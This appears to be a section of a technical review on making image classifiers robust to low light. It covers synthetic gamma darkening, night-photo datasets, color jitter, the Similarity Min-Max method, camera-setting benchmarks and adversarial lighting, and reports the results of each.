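Researchers usually make artificial night images by changing the gamma and adding noise. *LLNet* (2015), a method for brightening dark pictures, draws gamma powers from 2 to 5, which darken a grey pixel from 0.4 to between 0.16 and 0.01, and then adds Gaussian noise. The paper notes that real low-light images may also contain photon noise and rounding errors. *Low-Light Image and Video Enhancement Using Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the same procedure and says that the gamma step tends to introduce artefacts and color deviations.

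The order of the gamma change and the noise also matters. *Harnessing Multi-View Perspective of Light Fields for Low-Light Imaging* (2020) shows that applying a power curve to a noisy image mixes the noise with the signal. Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.04 and noise moves it to 0.01 or 0.07. A gamma power of 0.5 turns these three values into 0.2, 0.1 and 0.26, so equal errors become unequal. Camera noise becomes asymmetric in this way because it arises before the camera's tone curve, whereas noise added after a gamma change stays symmetric.

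### Collections of dark photographs

ExDark and Dark Class consist of ordinary photographs of dark scenes. ExDark, the earlier of the two, is used mainly for object detection, where a network also has to locate each object. Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024) collected the Dark Class pictures from the internet and mobile phones for *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection*. Most of them have an average pixel value between 40 and 80 out of 255, or about 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

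Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) assembled CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night) from ImageNet, COCO and ExDark in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*. A network is trained only on daytime photographs and tested on night ones, so CODaN suits a comparison of training methods better than ExDark or Dark Class does.

To make ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues displayed existing ImageNet pictures on a screen, which gives off its own light, and photographed them in a dark room under controlled lamps with many camera settings. Its successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses prints instead of a screen. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*.

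| Collection | Photographs | Classes | Light and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | 7,363 | 12 | dark scenes of many kinds, uncontrolled |
| Dark Class | 3,853 | 19 | dark scenes of many kinds, uncontrolled |
| CODaN | 10,000 daytime for training, 2,500 daytime and 2,500 night for testing | 10 | uncontrolled |
| ImageNet-ES | 202,000, from 2,000 originals | 200 | room lights on or off, automatic exposure or a grid of manual settings |
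| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 192,000, from 1,000 originals | 200 | six lamp arrangements, automatic exposure or 27 manual settings |

The CODaN sizes are those that later users report. Lengyel and colleagues themselves give 300 test photographs per class.

Both ImageNet-ES test sets combine three ISO values (250, 2000 and 16000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The slowest shutter and widest aperture let in about 2,560 times as much light as the fastest and narrowest. With ISO included, the brightest setting is more than 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. Many of the pictures are nearly black or nearly white, so an average over all 27 settings measures tolerance of overexposure as much as of darkness.

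### Color jitter at night

Lengyel and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CODaN's daytime photographs with and without random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They also tested a color-invariant layer, which replaces the network's input image with a map of edges. The layer divides the difference in intensity between neighbouring points by the local intensity. Halving the light halves both values, so it does not change the ratio.

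| Training | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| No jitter | 79.0% | 36.0% |
| Random color jitter | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| Each image standardized | about 63% | about 42% |
| Color-invariant layer, no jitter | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| Color-invariant layer and jitter | 81.5% | 59.7% |

Random jitter raised accuracy on real night photographs by 12.3 points without reducing daytime accuracy. This is a large gain, and any worst-case method has to improve on it. The color-invariant layer raised night accuracy by more than jitter did, without any search, and adding jitter to the layer raised it by another 6 points.

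Standardizing each image, which exactly cancels brightness and contrast changes if no pixel values clip, did not solve the problem. Lengyel and colleagues conclude that removing the difference between day and night takes more than intensity normalization. The 17-point fall on daytime photographs suggests that this preprocessing also harmed the network in some other way, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of cancelling brightness and contrast changes.

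The ceiling on this test is well below daytime accuracy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with labelled night photographs, on a different split of CODaN, and raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 71.5%. CODaN's night photographs show different objects in different places from the daytime ones, so some of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with light. Three papers report baseline accuracies of 48.3%, 53.3% and 55.0% for the same network design, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

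Training with random darkening also improves accuracy on artificial night images. Wu and colleagues darkened Caltech-256, a standard set of object photographs, with gamma powers from 1.5 to 4.5 and a further scaling. A ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs fell from 86.1% to 74.8% on the dark versions. Another trained on randomly darkened photographs scored 82.2% on them, recovering about two thirds of the loss. A vision transformer lost less, falling from 91.6% to 85.0%, and training on randomly darkened photographs raised its score to 90.4%.

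Brightening the test photographs, an alternative to changing the training, has mixed results. On Dark Class, where the networks learned from dark photographs, Wu and colleagues tried 12 brightening methods with a ResNet-50. Accuracy ranged from 77.1% to 81.7%, compared with 78.6% without brightening. Removing noise can make results worse. When Wang and colleagues added a standard denoising step before detecting faces in dark street scenes, average precision dropped from 41.3% to 24.5% because the step blurred details that the detector needed.

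### Similarity Min-Max

The closest published relative of worst-case darkening is a method that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Similarity Min-Max*. One network learns to darken photographs in a harmful way, and the classifier then learns to resist it. Neither sees a real night photograph during training. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on daytime photographs in the usual way, then freeze it.
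2. Train a darkening module. For each photograph I, draw a target exposure at random between 0 and 0.5, and teach the module to produce a copy D(I) with that exposure whose features differ as much as possible from those of the original.
3. Freeze the darkening module and resume training the classifier on the originals and their dark copies, teaching it to label both correctly and to give them similar features.

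If F(I) stands for the list of features that the classifier extracts from image I, the two stages pull in opposite directions on one quantity:

maximize over F, minimize over D: Sim(F(I), F(D(I)))

In step 2, Sim is the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the feature-by-feature products of the two lists, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Step 3 uses a related measure in which a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the target features.

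Both halves have a trivial solution. The darkening module could paint every picture black, and the classifier could give every picture the same features. The slowly updated copy and the classification loss prevent the second. To prevent the first, Luo and colleagues make the module hit its target exposure, keep the colors balanced and vary the darkening gradually across the picture, except at the edges of objects. Each pixel also has to follow a fixed family of curves, which applies this formula eight times:

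x′ = α · x² + (1 − α) · x

With α = 0.1, eight rounds darken a grey pixel from 0.4 to 0.23 and a highlight from 0.9 to 0.81. The module uses a separate α for every pixel and color channel, so it is far more flexible than a single gamma setting. The curve alone would leave white pixels at 1, so a further adjustment lets them darken too.

During step 3 the target exposures lie between 0 and 0.2, with random variation across pixels and patches. The full method reached 65.9% on CODaN's night photographs, against 53.3% for the classifier it started from and 60.3% for the color-invariant layer in the same comparison. Luo and colleagues then replaced or removed one part at a time:

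| Darkening used in training | Night accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| One fixed brightness factor | 58.0% |
| One fixed gamma power | 64.0% |
| Learned, with neither similarity term | 64.1% |
| Learned, without the term that lowers similarity | 64.6% |
| Learned, without the term that raises similarity | 64.9% |
| Full method | 65.9% |

Applying the same gamma power to every photograph gives 85% of the total improvement. The adversarial part, which teaches the module to make features dissimilar, adds 1.3 points (about 33 of the 2,500 photographs) when the classifier also learns to restore the similarity, and 0.8 points when it does not. Luo and colleagues average three runs for the full method but don't report the spread, so a gain of this size could be partly due to chance. The fixed versions also had some advantage, because the researchers tried several strengths for each and reported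 the best score.

Gamma beats a brightness factor by 6 points, which is more than any gain from the adversary. This is surprising because scaling describes uniformly weaker light better. Lamps may be the reason, since in a night street they stay white while everything around them goes dark, and a gamma change has roughly this effect on a daytime picture. MAET, which imitates the camera more closely by simulating a sensor's noise and processing, did not help more, reaching 56.5% in Luo and colleagues' version.

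They compare their darkening module to adversarial training, because it produces the worst cases for the classifier to learn from. It differs from worst-case training on brightness or gamma in several ways:

- **Goal.** The module lowers feature similarity and never looks at the label. Suppose a photograph has features (1, 0), its dark copy has (1, 3), and the classifier's decision depends only on the first feature. The similarity falls from 1 to 0.32, yet the prediction does not change. A search for the highest classification loss would ignore this copy.
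- **Darkness.** Chance sets the overall exposure. The module decides only how to distribute the darkness over tones, colors and parts of the picture, whereas a gamma search would pick the exposure itself.
- **Timing.** The module learns against the original classifier and then stays fixed, whereas worst-case training keeps searching. Luo and colleagues tried alternating between the two networks, and night accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.8%, which they put down to unstable training.

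The last result does not rule out an ordinary gamma search during training. Alternating training is difficult when two neural networks have to stay in balance, but a search over one gamma setting has no second network to train.

Luo and colleagues also applied the method to street scenes, where the network labels every pixel. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 34.3% to 44.9% on one collection of night scenes and from 30.6% to 40.2% on another. The color-invariant layer reached 41.2% and 34.5% on the same two collections.

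### Augmentation and real camera settings

ImageNet-ES allows a direct comparison between software corruptions and real exposures, because the same ResNet-50 can be tested on both. Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the network with different augmentations. "Basic" means color jitter, solarizing and posterizing, and "Advanced" adds AugMix and DeepAugment. For the last three rows, they replaced half of the training pictures with camera captures from the ImageNet-ES validation set.

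| Fine-tuning | Original images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With basic changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With basic and advanced changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Camera captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Camera captures, basic changes | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Camera captures, basic and advanced changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

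Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by 1.3 points on the real captures. Color jitter and the other basic augmentations raised it by less than a point on both. Training on real captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by about 6 points, but those captures came from the same room and camera as the test images. The fine-tuning used only the 1,000 source pictures in the validation set, so the results show how augmentation affects an already trained network rather than its effect over a full training run.

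By contrast, a published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix throughout outperformed a plain ResNet-50 in the same paper's tests. It scored 61.4% over all manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the plain network, and 53.3% compared with 32.2% under automatic exposure. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, the 2025 paper by Baek and colleagues reports 36.2% for the augmented network and 17.6% for the plain one under automatic exposure. But both papers list a larger pretraining dataset for the augmented network, which may account for part of its lead. Neither study tests AugMix without DeepAugment, so AugMix's own contribution to these results is unknown.

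Random color changes also help little after a photograph is taken. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods that adapt a vision-language model to each picture by comparing its predictions on altered copies. Adding hue, saturation and brightness changes to the alterations lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES for all seven methods, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, and made almost no difference on the Diverse version. Taking several real photographs at different camera settings and combining the model's predictions by vote reached 87.9% accuracy, nearly 30 points above the best of the seven. Im and colleagues argue that later processing often cannot recover light that the sensor never measured. The same limit applies to anything a classifier learns in training.

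### How the way of photographing changes the result

The way a print is photographed can itself affect accuracy. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the source pictures from ImageNet-ES Diverse and photographed them in four ways, with small or large prints and with or without zoom. They used the same five light levels and 27 manual settings each time. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy under automatic exposure ranged from 53.9% to 87.6%, compared with 28.4% on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures.

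For the two ResNet-50s, the procedure decides whether augmentation appears to help. Here "augmented" means DeepAugment and AugMix together.

| Photographs | Automatic exposure, plain | Automatic exposure, augmented | Average of manual settings, plain | Average of manual settings, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES Diverse | 11.7% | 26.0% | 10.2% | 21.0% |
| Small print | 20.0% | 64.3% | 14.8% | 33.1% |
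| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0% | 61.0% | 16.6% | 40.3% |
| Large print | 70.0% | 71.0% | 39.8% | 48.3% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3% | 71.7% | 41.0% | 49.5% |

Under automatic exposure, the gain shrinks from 44 points with small prints to 1 point or less with large ones. The light levels did not change between rows two and five, so most of the gain on small prints probably comes from tolerance of lost detail and printing artefacts, which AugMix and DeepAugment prepare a network for, and little from tolerance of dim light. Across the manual settings, which include severe under- and overexposure, the gain is still about 8.5 points with large prints. These figures are rough because there were only 20 source pictures, each worth 5 points.

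Yuan and colleagues suggest several reasons why the released photographs are so much harder than the new ones. The released photographs look darker and blurrier, and the camera may have set its exposure for the large white area around a small print, leaving the print too dark. They could not check this without the uncropped originals. If they are right, part of the darkness in ImageNet-ES Diverse comes from a metering error rather than a lack of light.

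Another test used photographs of four model objects (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting, taken directly rather than from prints. Under automatic exposure, the plain ResNet-50 was right in 6 of 12 cases and the augmented one in 8, but 12 cases are too few to establish a difference between them.

### From artificial changes to real ones

Before these camera experiments, Taori and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to differences between real collections of photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

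The fine-tuning results on ImageNet-ES fit this finding, since AugMix and DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-C but not on real captures. The exception fits too, since among three transformers with about 90 million weights each, the one trained only on ImageNet reached 60.1% on ImageNet-ES under automatic exposure, while two trained on much larger datasets reached 66.3% and 74.5%.

On CODaN, by contrast, color jitter and a fixed gamma change each raised accuracy on real night photographs by more than 10 points, even though both are artificial. The results may differ because some training changes resemble the real ones more closely than others, which Mintun and colleagues found to matter on artificial corruptions. Darkening a picture resembles night in at least one respect, whereas few of AugMix's operations do. A high score on ImageNet-C, which includes no darkening, is then a poor guide to performance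 at night, but artificial darkening in training can still help.

### Lighting chosen to fool the network

No one seems to have published a trial yet that trains a classifier on the highest-loss gamma settings and tests it on real dark photographs. In the nearest experiments, Huang and colleagues trained on harmful tone curves but tested on ImageNet-C, and Robey and colleagues tested on real dark photographs of house numbers but searched over the settings of a generative network instead of gamma.

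In an early trial, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) compared training with random and adversarial lighting and tested the networks on real photographs, though not ones taken in low light. They built a renderer, a program that computes how a three-dimensional object looks under given lighting, that could also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the lighting. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 alone, with 100 added images rendered under random lighting, or with 100 rendered under lighting chosen to fool the network. For the test, they projected patterns of light onto oranges in a laboratory and took 500 photographs.

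| Added to CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6% |
| 100 images, random lighting | 40.4% |
| 100 images, adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

All three kinds of network scored about 77% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, and each figure in the table averages five networks. Adversarial lighting beat random lighting by 25 points, its largest lead on real photographs in any experiment described here. However, the test contains only one class, so a network that had simply become more likely to predict "orange" would also score well.

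The lighting in this trial could also vary in far more ways than a brightness or gamma setting. It took 147 numbers to describe, 49 for each color channel, and could brighten one side of an object while darkening the other. When Liu and colleagues restricted the search to natural skylight, which their model describes with three numbers, lighting that fooled a classifier was harder to find but still existed.
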